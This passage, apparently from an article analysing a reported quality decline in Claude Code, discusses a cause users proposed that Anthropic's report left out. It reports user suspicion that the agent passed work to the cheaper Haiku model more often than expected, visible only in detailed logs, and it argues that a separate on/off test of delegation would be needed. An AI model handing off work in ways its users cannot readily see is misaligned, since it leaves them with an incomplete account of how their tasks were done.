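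Users also suggested a cause that Anthropic had left out. According to InfoQ (2026), some had noticed that Claude Code passed work to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, which they could see only in detailed logs. Anthropic's ablation of the prompt doesn't test this. To do that, Anthropic would have to run the same tasks with delegation switched on and off. Even if delegation made a difference, the three changes in Anthropic's report could all still be causes of the decline.
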